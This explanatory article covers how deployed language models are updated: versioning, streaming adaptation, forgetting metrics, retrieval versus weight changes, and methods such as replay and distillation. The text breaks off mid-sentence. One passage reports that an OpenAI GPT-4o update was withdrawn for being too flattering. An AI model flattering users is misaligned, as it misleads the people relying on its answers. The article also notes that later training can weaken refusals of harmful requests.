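# Updating Language Models After Deployment: Streaming Adaptation Under Tight Resources and the Unsolved Problems of Safety

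## What updating a deployed language model involves

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer trains and tests it, then releases a fixed version. An update is a lasting change to the model's behaviour after release, nearly always made by further training, which alters the numbers inside the model. Operators want updates because facts, users and tasks change while the released version does not. But further training can damage abilities the model already had, and tests of the old version are only a limited guide to how the new one will behave.

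### Weights, training and use

The numbers inside the model are its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, describes a weight as a value that sets how strongly one unit of a network affects another unit connected to it. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, example by example, until the network's output is useful.

Developers train a language model in stages: pre-training, fine-tuning and alignment (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Static Models*). *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a range of 1 to 20 trillion tokens for pre-training, where a token is a word or part of one. At each position in the text, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but follows instructions badly. Fine-tuning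 means training an already trained model further on new examples, which at this stage are instructions paired with good answers. In alignment, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Testers often measure its strength by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behavior, so later training can accidentally make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

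A model's weights don't change while people use it. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. A user who corrects a mistake adds text to the conversation but leaves the weights as they were. Chatbots that seem to remember their users save notes in a separate database and read them back later, as Transformer explains. Retrieval systems similarly look up documents when a user asks a question and place them in the prompt. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reasonably counts such external memory as one of the places where a system can learn. But the hard problems of updating mostly concern the weights, because an operator can delete a note in a database far more easily than a change spread over billions of weights.

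### How large commercial models change at present

Developers usually train a model, stop training and save a frozen copy of the weights, then test and deploy that copy. Freezing the weights keeps the test results relevant, because people get the same model that passed. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, gives the customer's view: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

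The big providers still work this way in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and a revised model gets a new name. OpenAI also offers a name, "chat-latest", whose underlying model changes. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the name pointed to a new snapshot on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August, roughly every three to six weeks. In the same entries, OpenAI recommends other, named models for production use.

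A model's behaviour can change slightly even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic warns that it can change the software around a model, such as the safety classifiers or the way tokens are sampled, and that customers may notice small differences. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images without changing the model's name.

Some companies go much faster. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on signals from its users' sessions. It says this process produces a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, every five hours. Each checkpoint is still a separate version, but people have little time to examine it before the next one.

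### New versions, continual adaptation and streaming

Three practices go under the name of updating, and they carry different risks.

Most commonly, the provider periodically makes a new version. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, noted that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since launch, and quoted OpenAI's description of its method, which starts from a pre-trained base model. A provider can return to that base each time, so damage done in one version need not carry over to the next. Automating the schedule changes the practice little. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a vendor's guide, uses "continuous training" for a pipeline that runs only when triggered, for instance by a date or a fall in measured accuracy.

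Continual adaptation means updating one model repeatedly, with each update starting from the result of the last, while trying to preserve what the model already does well. Damage can accumulate because, as Hou and colleagues observe, every round of training risks eroding what earlier rounds established. The data usually arrive in batches large enough to split into training and test sets, and the operator can train on each training set several times before releasing the updated model.

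In streaming adaptation, data arrive in small pieces, the model usually sees each piece only once, and it has to learn while people are using it. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) lists the constraints that researchers who study data streams normally accept: a single pass over the data, very little computing time per example, memory that grows more slowly than the stream, and a model that can make a prediction at any moment.

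A stream leaves no obvious place for a separate test, so researchers use a rule called test-then-train, or prequential evaluation. Suppose a model sorts customers' messages by department. It assigns a message to billing, and a clerk moves it to refunds. The system records an error before training on the corrected example. Each example is a fair test because the model has not trained on it yet, and the running average of the scores shows how well the model is keeping up. *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026), a method for adapting language models, applies the same rule to small chunks of data, scoring each chunk only once, before training on it.

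*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) recommends this kind of scoring for language models because it needs no separate test set. However, it does need a correct answer soon after each prediction, and people chatting with an assistant rarely supply one. It also measures performance only on the inputs that arrive in the stream. If nobody has asked about French grammar this month, the running average will not show that the model's French has got worse.

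### Adapters and quantization

Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. An adapter is a cheaper arrangement, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a language model multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix of weights $W$. With LoRA the layer computes

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx,$$

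where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix, $A$ is a short, wide one, and $\alpha/r$ is a constant that scales their effect. Leaving the constant aside, the layer now behaves as if its weights were $W + BA$. The number $r$, the rank, is the width of the narrow side, and it decides how much there is to train. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that.

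Because $W$ does not change, the operator can remove the adapter and get the old model back. But adapters are not safe, at least while they are switched on, because users then get the sum of $W$ and the adapter. Celik and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a few successive rounds of LoRA training severely damaged a model's general abilities and its instruction-following.

Quantization saves memory by storing weights as low-precision numbers. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a little overhead. But a 4-bit code has only sixteen possible values, and training adjusts weights by very small amounts. Rounding erases any adjustment smaller than half the gap between adjacent values. People who train quantized models therefore usually leave the stored weights unchanged and train an adapter at higher precision.

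### Forgetting and plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new material. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks. Training on task B adjusts the weights to fit B's examples, without preserving the values that task A relied on. Remedies include replay, which mixes stored earlier examples into the new training.

Plasticity is a model's remaining ability to learn new things. It trades off against stability. Freezing every weight, for example, would prevent all forgetting but also stop the model from learning.

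Operators sometimes want a model to forget. Cossu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift, which is gradual or sudden change in the incoming data. In virtual drift, new kinds of input appear while the old answers remain correct, as when a support assistant starts getting questions about a new product. In real drift, the correct answer to an old question changes, as when the company rewrites its refund policy. The assistant should keep its old answers under virtual drift but drop the outdated ones under real drift, which a training method that resists all forgetting will fail to do.

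### The accuracy table and backward transfer

To measure forgetting, researchers use a table that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced. The model learns tasks $1$ to $T$ in order, and after each stage the tester measures it on all of them. The entry $R(i,j)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after stage $i$. Backward transfer is the mean change on the earlier tasks between the moment the model had just learned each one and the end of training:

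$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\bigl(R(T,j)-R(j,j)\bigr)$$

With two tasks the sum has one term. Take a model with these invented scores:

| | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|
| After learning A | 80% | 35% |
| After learning B | 60% | 75% |

Backward transfer is 60 minus 80, or minus 20 percentage points. A positive value would mean that learning B had improved accuracy on A. The average accuracy at the end is 67.5%, which does not by itself show that accuracy on A fell.

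In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in twenty successive versions of the task, each with the digits rotated to a different angle. The network forgot more when it trained for five passes over each version instead of one. Backward transfer fell from minus 8 points to minus 40, and final average accuracy fell from 53% to 43%. The network had only two hidden layers of 100 units, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to what would happen in a language model, but their direction is a reason not to assume that longer training makes a better update.

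A gain of 20 points on one earlier task and a loss of 20 on another give a backward transfer of zero. The measure also doesn't reflect a drop in the middle of training that recovers by the end. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion measure, called forgetting, based on the largest drop seen on each task during training. A low score may not mean that the knowledge is gone. Hou and colleagues report work showing that part of the measured loss in language models is recoverable.

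The formula compares the end of training with the moment after each task in the sequence, so it leaves out the thousands of things a deployed model could already do before its first update. An operator has to add a row for the release and columns for abilities that no update was meant to change, such as refusing harmful requests. Even then, two versions can both score 80% but fail on different questions. A customer can therefore still encounter a regression, which is something the previous version did correctly and the updated one does not.

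### Who controls an update, and who can test it

When a model runs on a provider's servers, one company holds the weights, the training data and the tests, and it can switch every user to another version at once. Customers see only outputs. They can test a new version with their own questions, and OpenAI gives notice before it retires a model so that they have time to do so, but the provider decides when the old version is retired.

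An organisation that runs its own model has more control but usually fewer ways to check what an update has changed. It starts from weights that another company has published, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Shi and colleagues describe this as a relationship between a supplier and a consumer, in which the consumer often cannot collect data or run hardware on the supplier's scale. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model on medical records can test it on medical questions, but it probably lacks the supplier's original training data and full set of safety tests, so it would have difficulty finding out what else has changed.

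On a personal device, control is awkwardly split between the manufacturer and the owner. The manufacturer writes the procedure by which a phone's model learns from its owner's messages, and can test that procedure in advance. It cannot test the resulting models, because each phone ends up with different weights, trained on data that may never leave it. The owner has the updated model but no test suite to check it with. In IBM's article, Goodhart raises the more general worry that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users, which could affect security and consistency.

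### The stages of one update

An update begins with collecting data, which may be documents, corrected answers or records of what users did with the model's output. Cursor uses such records, which its software turns into a training signal. The operator then filters the data, removing duplicates, errors and private information, and may also catch anything an attacker has planted. People can inspect a sample when the data come in monthly batches, but in a stream an automatic filter has to make nearly all of these decisions.

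Training then produces a candidate, and testing compares it with the version in use on both new and old material. Updating in batches leaves a natural pause at this point. Snowflake stresses that each run has known inputs and a distinct result, so staff can record both and approve or reject the candidate before it reaches users. Streaming adaptation has no such pause unless the operator builds one, for example by training a copy in the background and swapping it in only after it passes the tests.

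Release often starts with an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old. Developers continue monitoring afterwards because tests can miss problems that nobody thought to look for. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that proved too flattering, and later withdrew it. By OpenAI's account, it launched the update because the evaluations and the A/B test had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off. No test in the release process measured flattery.

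That last step is rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. A provider that has kept the old weights can do this by redirecting traffic. In streaming adaptation, the operator must have saved copies along the way and must work out which of them predates the fault. Rolling back also discards anything useful the model learned after that copy was saved. On a phone, the saved copy takes up the owner's storage, and the owner may be the only person to notice a fault.

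## Why deployed models go out of date and when their weights must change

Operators who can keep a model current without changing its weights avoid most of the work of testing an update and the risk of having to roll it back. Whether they can depends on what has changed since the model's release.

### Four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a UC Berkeley-led comparison of update methods, distinguishes four cases. The model may be used in a new domain, a fact may change on a particular day, a trend may shift slowly, or the model's own actions may change its environment.

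When a company uses a general model for specialised work, the model faces a new domain. It lacks the formats and conventions of that work, though nothing it learned earlier has become false. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models to such work by training LoRA adapters, as Transformer reports.

Facts can change within hours. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) presents a test built from dated changes recorded on Wikipedia. One example is the title of world's richest person, which Larry Ellison took from Elon Musk on 10 September 2025, after a jump in Oracle's share price, and lost to him again on 11 September. ChatGPT and Gemini can handle such a question by searching the web. An operator relying on weight updates would have had to train, test and release one within a day, and then another after the title changed back.

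Some changes are gradual and have no specific date. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, has a new release every few months, and the usual way of writing PyTorch code changes over time with these releases. A coding assistant trained two years ago will mostly write code that still runs, but more and more of it will look dated.

A coding agent such as Cursor's Composer also changes the environment it works in. If it renames a function, later edits that refer to that function have to use the new name, even though nothing outside the session has changed.

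### How fast models go out of date

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data end. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) measures what happens around that date using Daily Oracle, a test of 31,510 questions that language models wrote from daily news covering January 2020 to December 2024. Each question is phrased as a prediction, such as which New York Mets player would go on the injured list before a game on 29 May 2024. A model may recall the answer if it was trained on later text. Otherwise it has to forecast it.

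Across the models Dai and colleagues tested, average accuracy fell over the five years from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on four-way multiple-choice questions. These are drops of about 14 and 7 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative declines of 21.55% and 11.33%. By the end of 2024, the average model did barely better on true/false questions than guessing, which scores 50%, partly because two of the models often refused to predict and each refusal counted as an error.

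Several models lost accuracy faster after their cutoff. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% a year before its cutoff of April 2023 and by about 19% a year afterwards. But its true/false accuracy fell more slowly after the cutoff than before it, so the rate of decline can differ by question type even within one model.

Accuracy also depends less on the training cutoff than one might expect. All the models tested on Daily Oracle began to lose accuracy faster around September 2021, whatever their cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suspect the reason is that training data overrepresents text from before then. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) similarly found that accuracy on clinical guidelines fell roughly linearly with the guideline's year, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

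*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a version of Llama 2 whose training data end in September 2022. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model names Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. Tuchel left the club in December 2020, so the answer was already out of date at the cutoff. The paper calls this stale recall and distinguishes it from confabulation, in which the model names somebody who never held the post.

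More capable models can go out of date faster. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, cites earlier experiments in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about the future. The absolute figures in all such tests are open to some doubt, because results can depend on how the prompt is worded. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether language models can spot false citations, found that rewording the prompt moved the rate of false alarms on recent papers by 10 to 37 percentage points.

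Decay depends heavily on the subject. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion weights on 114 successive web crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, and compared each model with one trained on the whole period at once. The table gives the excess perplexity for models trained month by month without replay, converted to percentages from the logarithms in the paper.

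| Material | Text from the model's own time | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | 0% | 19% |
| Stack Overflow answers on programming | 5% | 15% |
| Wikipedia facts that changed | 3% | 7% |
| Documentation of NumPy, an older code library | 7% | 7% |
| Answers on a mathematics forum | 3% | 1% |

A coding assistant needs updating far more often than a mathematics tutor. Perplexity is only a rough measure of usefulness, but Li and colleagues used it because accuracy scores were too noisy for models of this size.

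### What training on newer text recovers

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, used Daily Oracle to measure how much of the loss an update can repair. They further trained six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages collected after each model's cutoff. On questions about events after the cutoff, the models' average score rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gain was 0.09, and one of the smallest models got slightly worse.

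The side effects looked mild. The average over thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model, and scores on older news questions rose by 0.027. Öncel and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the models were also training on a good deal of old material, since only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new crawls had never appeared in an earlier one.

However, these averages combine gains and losses. Over 191 comparisons, the models lost roughly 0.6 previously correct answers for each new correct answer they gained. OLMo2-7B, the model that improved most, went from wrong to right on 25% of the newer true/false questions and from right to wrong on 13%. Some of these changes must come from guessing, since any small disturbance can flip a guess on a true/false question. But guessing probably doesn't explain all of them, because the ratio of losses to gains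 was similar on multiple-choice questions, where the figures were 12% and 6%.

Training further also takes less computation than starting again. On general web text, Li and colleagues roughly matched the performance of a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computation. But Li's group and Öncel's group both worked with base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. Öncel and colleagues repeated the instruction training afterwards on two of their models and found that the new knowledge mostly survived. None of their thirteen general tests measured whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

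A gain of 0.043 is modest if the goal is to answer questions about recent news. When Dai and colleagues gave their models the article containing the answer, accuracy approached 90%.

### The case for looking things up

The argument against weight updates rests mainly on that result. With retrieval, a company that changes its refund policy can replace one document, and staff can see which document the assistant used and delete it if needed. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) contrasts this with knowledge held in weights, which is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), retrieval is now the default for businesses that want a model to answer questions about documents it wasn't trained on.

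Some commentators doubt that models need to learn after release at all. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that models without continual learning could still transform society. That may well be true, but a model can transform society and still need updates. Lambert's forecast rests partly on how well models use long prompts. Several models now accept one to two million tokens at once, which leaves plenty of room for notes.

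### Where retrieval falls short

Retrieval makes the answer depend on the search system, and if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote it. The model may also not search at all. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) points out that retrieval depends on the model recognising that it needs outside information, which often fails when the model has enough partial knowledge to give a confident wrong answer. The Tuchel answer is the sort of mistake one would expect from this. An operator can force a search on every question, but then has to pay for each one.

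Dates cause further trouble. Liu and colleagues report that ordinary retrieval struggled on their test of changing facts, as did several methods that change the weights. Search systems usually rank records by similarity of meaning, which captures dates poorly. Their own system, Chronos, adds a term for time:

$$\text{score} = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here $s$ is similarity of meaning, $\Delta$ is the gap between the record's date and the period in question, $\tau$ sets how quickly a record loses value as $\Delta$ grows, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

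Suppose someone asks who was the world's richest person on 20 August 2025. The correct record is Musk's, dated 8 June 2024, 438 days earlier. Ellison's record is dated only 21 days from the date in the question, but after it. If the two records are equally similar to the question, the formula ranks Ellison's first. Chronos therefore retrieves several records and arranges them on a timeline, from which the model can work out that Musk still held the title in August.

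Dai and colleagues found that accuracy still declined over the years when models could retrieve news articles, and for most models it declined even when they were given the article containing the answer. They conclude that the models' internal representations of language and events had become outdated. They may be right, but accuracy could also have declined because later articles or questions were harder. In autumn 2024, for instance, the researchers changed the models that wrote the questions, although that could affect only the last few months.

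Text in the prompt also costs money every time a question is asked. Suppose notes add $n$ tokens to every question, each token costs $p$, and an update that would replace the notes costs $C$, including testing. The update recovers its cost after $C/(np)$ questions. With invented figures of 50,000 tokens, $0.10 per million tokens and $1,000 per update, that is 200,000 questions. Providers can make the notes cheaper by storing them in processed form for reuse, which raises the number of questions needed. If the facts change before the 200,000th question, the operator has to pay for another update before the first has recovered its cost.

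Finally, some skills are hard to pick up from text. Reading a manual doesn't make a weak model good at using unfamiliar software, even if the manual describes how to do it. Finding out when training works better than providing text requires testing both on the same tasks.

### Eight methods on one model

The Berkeley researchers tried to do this in their July 2026 comparison of eight methods from four families. They took Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, and trained it in a series of stages. After each stage they tested it on every stage's questions, using the accuracy table that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced.

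| Family | Methods | What each stage passes on or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimization | GEPA, ACE | A rewritten prompt or a growing file of notes |
| Supervised training | SFT, SDFT | All the weights; SDFT also holds the model close to its previous version |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All the weights, trained on scores for the model's own answers |
| Context compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A compact store of processed text, or weight changes that reset after each input |

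The protocol calls for equal computing per stage, but the methods don't all receive it. Only SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO share a training schedule, one pass over 500 examples in about 16 steps, and all of these except SFT also generate eight trial answers per question. Cartridges trains on 8,192 synthetic conversations per stage, In-place TTT runs for 50 steps, and the prompt methods use paid cloud models. The results are therefore best read as a comparison of eight recipes with different computing budgets.

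More importantly, none of the eight is a retrieval method. GEPA and ACE accumulate instructions and notes, but neither searches a collection of documents for each question. The researchers' conclusion that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most settings is therefore weak evidence about whether a good search system would be enough.

### Three new domains in a row

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, and then about biology. GEPA learned fastest. Its finance accuracy rose by almost 40% during the finance stage but had fallen nearly all the way back by the end of the biology stage. ACE was slightly steadier but showed the same pattern.

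SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above those of the untrained model. SDPO also finished above the untrained model on finance and biology, and both methods kept tool use at around 55% to 60%. The compression methods' scores stayed flat or fell.

GEPA's forgetting is less serious than it sounds. The experiment carried a single prompt through all three stages, but an operator could keep a separate prompt for each domain and switch between them. The scores also reflect formatting as well as knowledge, because answers in the wrong format scored zero. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns of the same problem in supervised fine-tuning generally, where a model may improve by learning the format of the expected answer. The tests were small too. The tool-use test had 50 questions, so chance alone gives a standard error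 of about 7 points when accuracy is near 50%.

### Changed facts and catastrophic memorizing

The second experiment used copies of Wikipedia from 20 November and 1 December 2025, and from 1 January and 1 February 2026. Each pair of consecutive copies supplied 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. A separate set of 50 unchanged facts was used to check for damage. A good update would raise the score on changed facts and keep the score on unchanged facts the same.

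The researchers call failure at this "catastrophic memorizing". The model does not know which of its beliefs to revise, so it may keep an outdated one or corrupt one that was still correct. The score was the share of answers that overlapped sufficiently with the correct one, measured by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. An answer counted if $F_1$ was at least 0.5.

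GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 after the first stage and 0.24 after the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT had done best on new domains, but its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. SDPO's score fell less. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, with a peak gain of 6.2 points. Cartridges averaged 0.8 points below the untrained model, and In-place TTT's score barely changed.

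According to an appendix, many Wikipedia edits only reformat a page or reorder a list. One supposedly changed fact was São Paulo's twin city. The expected answer was Buenos Aires, but São Paulo has many twin cities. The researchers therefore kept only kinds of fact with a single checkable answer, used a language model to discard cosmetic edits, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers.

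On this cleaned version, the damage to unchanged facts largely disappeared. SFT and SDFT neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the final set of changed facts, while their scores on unchanged facts held roughly steady. For SDPO, the untrained model's score on the changed facts was 0.17.

This makes catastrophic memorizing look more like a result of bad data than a general property of these methods. Since the researchers changed both the data and the scoring, it isn't clear how much of the original damage was real. Either way, training on raw edits is risky. Even the best methods learned only a small fraction of the new facts, which retrieval could have supplied directly.

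### Slow trends and an agent's own actions

The test of slow change used American companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020. The model predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after filing. The untrained model scored around 50%. SDFT stayed near 50% on past years, but its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both. GEPA and GRPO got worse on future years, ACE fitted past years without predicting later ones, and SFT stayed near chance.

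The 62% score is weak evidence. Training moved forward a year at a time, so the last score on future filings can only cover 2020, which has 50 test filings. The score is six correct answers above chance, and that many lucky answers would not be unusual, though eight or nine would be. GEPA's failure is easier to believe, because its rewritten prompts show what went wrong. They contain generic advice about reading financial reports and little about which signals had stopped working.

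In the last experiment, agents carried out chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Software checked each step against the state of the mailbox. Here both ACE's notes and training helped. With the notes, the larger Qwen-32B completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Before training, Qwen-8B completed no chain longer than one step. After SFT on successful runs by a stronger model, it completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

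The two methods ran on different models, so the figures don't show which is better. ACE used much less data, however, building its notes from 25 to 30 chains, while the training for three-step chains used 1,360 successful runs. Room for longer prompts did not ensure success on long chains. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which accepts a million tokens, completed 7% of three-step Gmail chains, while DeepSeek V3.2 completed 30% with a limit one-eighth as large. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, so this is weak evidence at most that the amount of text a model can accept matters less than its ability to use that text.

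These results come from short sequences: three domains, three rounds of Wikipedia edits, six years of filings and chains of at most ten tasks. A model updated every day would go through more rounds in a week than most of these experiments contain, and damage could build up in ways that don't show up in such short tests. Apart from the Gmail tests, the results come from one 8-billion-weight model. Larger models may follow long notes better, which would favour text over weight changes, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a ranking.

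### A rule for choosing

The evidence supports a fairly simple test of whether the weights need to change. The operator takes cases the deployed model gets wrong and adds the correct, current information to the prompt by hand. If the model now succeeds, as most models did on most questions when Dai and colleagues supplied the article, the operator can leave the weights alone and improve the search or the notes. If it still fails, as Qwen-8B did in Gmail, the weights are probably the problem, and the operator needs either further training or a stronger model.

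If nearly every question needs the same long text, and that text rarely changes, training it into the weights may be cheaper than supplying it each time. Slow trends are often another reason to change the weights, because nobody can write down everything that has changed in, for example, how people use PyTorch. Periodically training a new version on filtered recent text is a reasonable way to keep up with such trends.

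Facts that can change before the operator finishes testing an update should stay in text, as should anything the operator may have to delete on request. So should the current state of an agent's environment. For example, an agent can learn through training how to rename an email label, but it still has to read the mailbox to find the label's current name.

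## How a model learns from a stream without losing what it knew

An ordinary training step uses only the current examples. This is enough when an operator shuffles all the data together. In a stream, however, new examples arrive without the old ones, and the model can lose abilities that no current example exercises. The remedies all change the training step, for instance by adding old examples, penalising certain changes or updating only a few weights.

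### Why a gradient step erases old abilities

Training measures error with a loss $L$, which is high when the model gives the correct answers a low probability. The gradient $\nabla L$ records how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. A training step moves all the weights $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

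The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, the same step changes the loss on an old task by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and performance on the old task improves too. If they conflict, the old loss rises, and training does not correct this because $L_{\text{old}}$ is not in the training rule.

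*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a toy model can lose its old behaviour completely. The model's output is a mixture of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new, and a weight $\beta$ sets the old curve's share. If the training data contain only new behaviour, the best fit is $\beta = 0$, even though the old curve matched the old behaviour exactly. If a tenth of the examples are old, the best fit is $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops long before such an optimum, so the toy model explains the direction of forgetting better than its size.

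Training on correct data can also cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier whose training answers are all correct but share a style specific to the task. Fitting that style can shift the classifier's boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

### Replay

Replay puts $L_{\text{old}}$ back into the training rule. If each batch contains 80 new examples and 20 stored ones, the gradient is a weighted average of the gradients on the new and stored examples, so training is less likely to take a step that badly damages the old task.

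Replay requires extra storage and training time. Celik and colleagues found that training took 126 hours with a replay buffer of 1,000 examples, compared with 68 hours without replay. Chen and colleagues note that replay adds no delay when the model answers questions. However, storing old examples from users may conflict with privacy obligations.

A fixed-size buffer also gets worse at representing the past as the stream gets longer. If the operator keeps a uniform random sample of 1,000 examples from a stream of a million, a skill with 500 examples in the stream will have, on average, half an example in the buffer. The operator can reserve places for rare skills, but only for those somebody has thought of. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern models also go through many rounds of training, so a buffer that protects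 general knowledge may still fail to protect instruction-following.

### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, keeps no old examples. After the model has learned task A, the operator estimates how much each weight matters to A. Training on task B then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\bigl(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\bigr)^2.$$

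Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value weight $i$ had when training on A finished, so the bracket measures how far it has moved since. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the operator cares about the old task relative to the new one. $F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$, estimated from its effect on the model's answers to A's questions:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

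If a small change in a weight barely alters those probabilities, $F_i$ is close to zero and the weight can move freely. Suppose one weight has an importance of 10 and another has 0.1, and training on B would move both by 0.1. The penalty is $0.05\lambda$ for the important weight and $0.0005\lambda$ for the other.

The operator has to store two extra numbers per protected weight and go through A's data once more to calculate $F$. Celik and colleagues reduced the storage by protecting only an adapter's weights, and their run took 77 hours.

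The importances describe small changes to one weight at a time. They are a poor guide to what happens when many weights move a long way together, which may be why, as Celik and colleagues report, such methods collapse when a model switches between very different domains, such as ordinary language and code. The penalties also accumulate, and Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* that over a long stream this makes the network less able to learn. Finally, the method needs task A to have a definite end, because that is when $F$ is calculated.

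### Distillation from the previous version

Very different weights can produce the same answers, so a penalty on weights restricts the model more than necessary. Distillation restricts the answers instead. The operator keeps the previous version as a teacher and trains the new one to minimise

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

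The term KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The constant $\mu$ sets the term's weight. The operator needs prompts $x$ but no stored answers, because the teacher supplies them.

This requires running a second model during training, or saving its outputs beforehand. It reliably protects the model's behavior only on the kinds of prompt the operator includes. It also preserves the teacher's mistakes, so it hinders the update under real drift, when old answers have to change.

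*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents SDFT, which uses a different teacher: the same model with a demonstration of the task in its prompt. The student sees only the question and writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. Because teacher and student differ only in their prompts, the targets tend to stay close to the model's existing behaviour. The paper reports better accuracy on new tasks than ordinary fine-tuning, with much less forgetting. But the method can teach only what the model can pick up from a demonstration. In the Berkeley comparison, SDFT did well on new domains but failed to learn changed facts.

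### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the correct answers come from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a scorer grades them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses as

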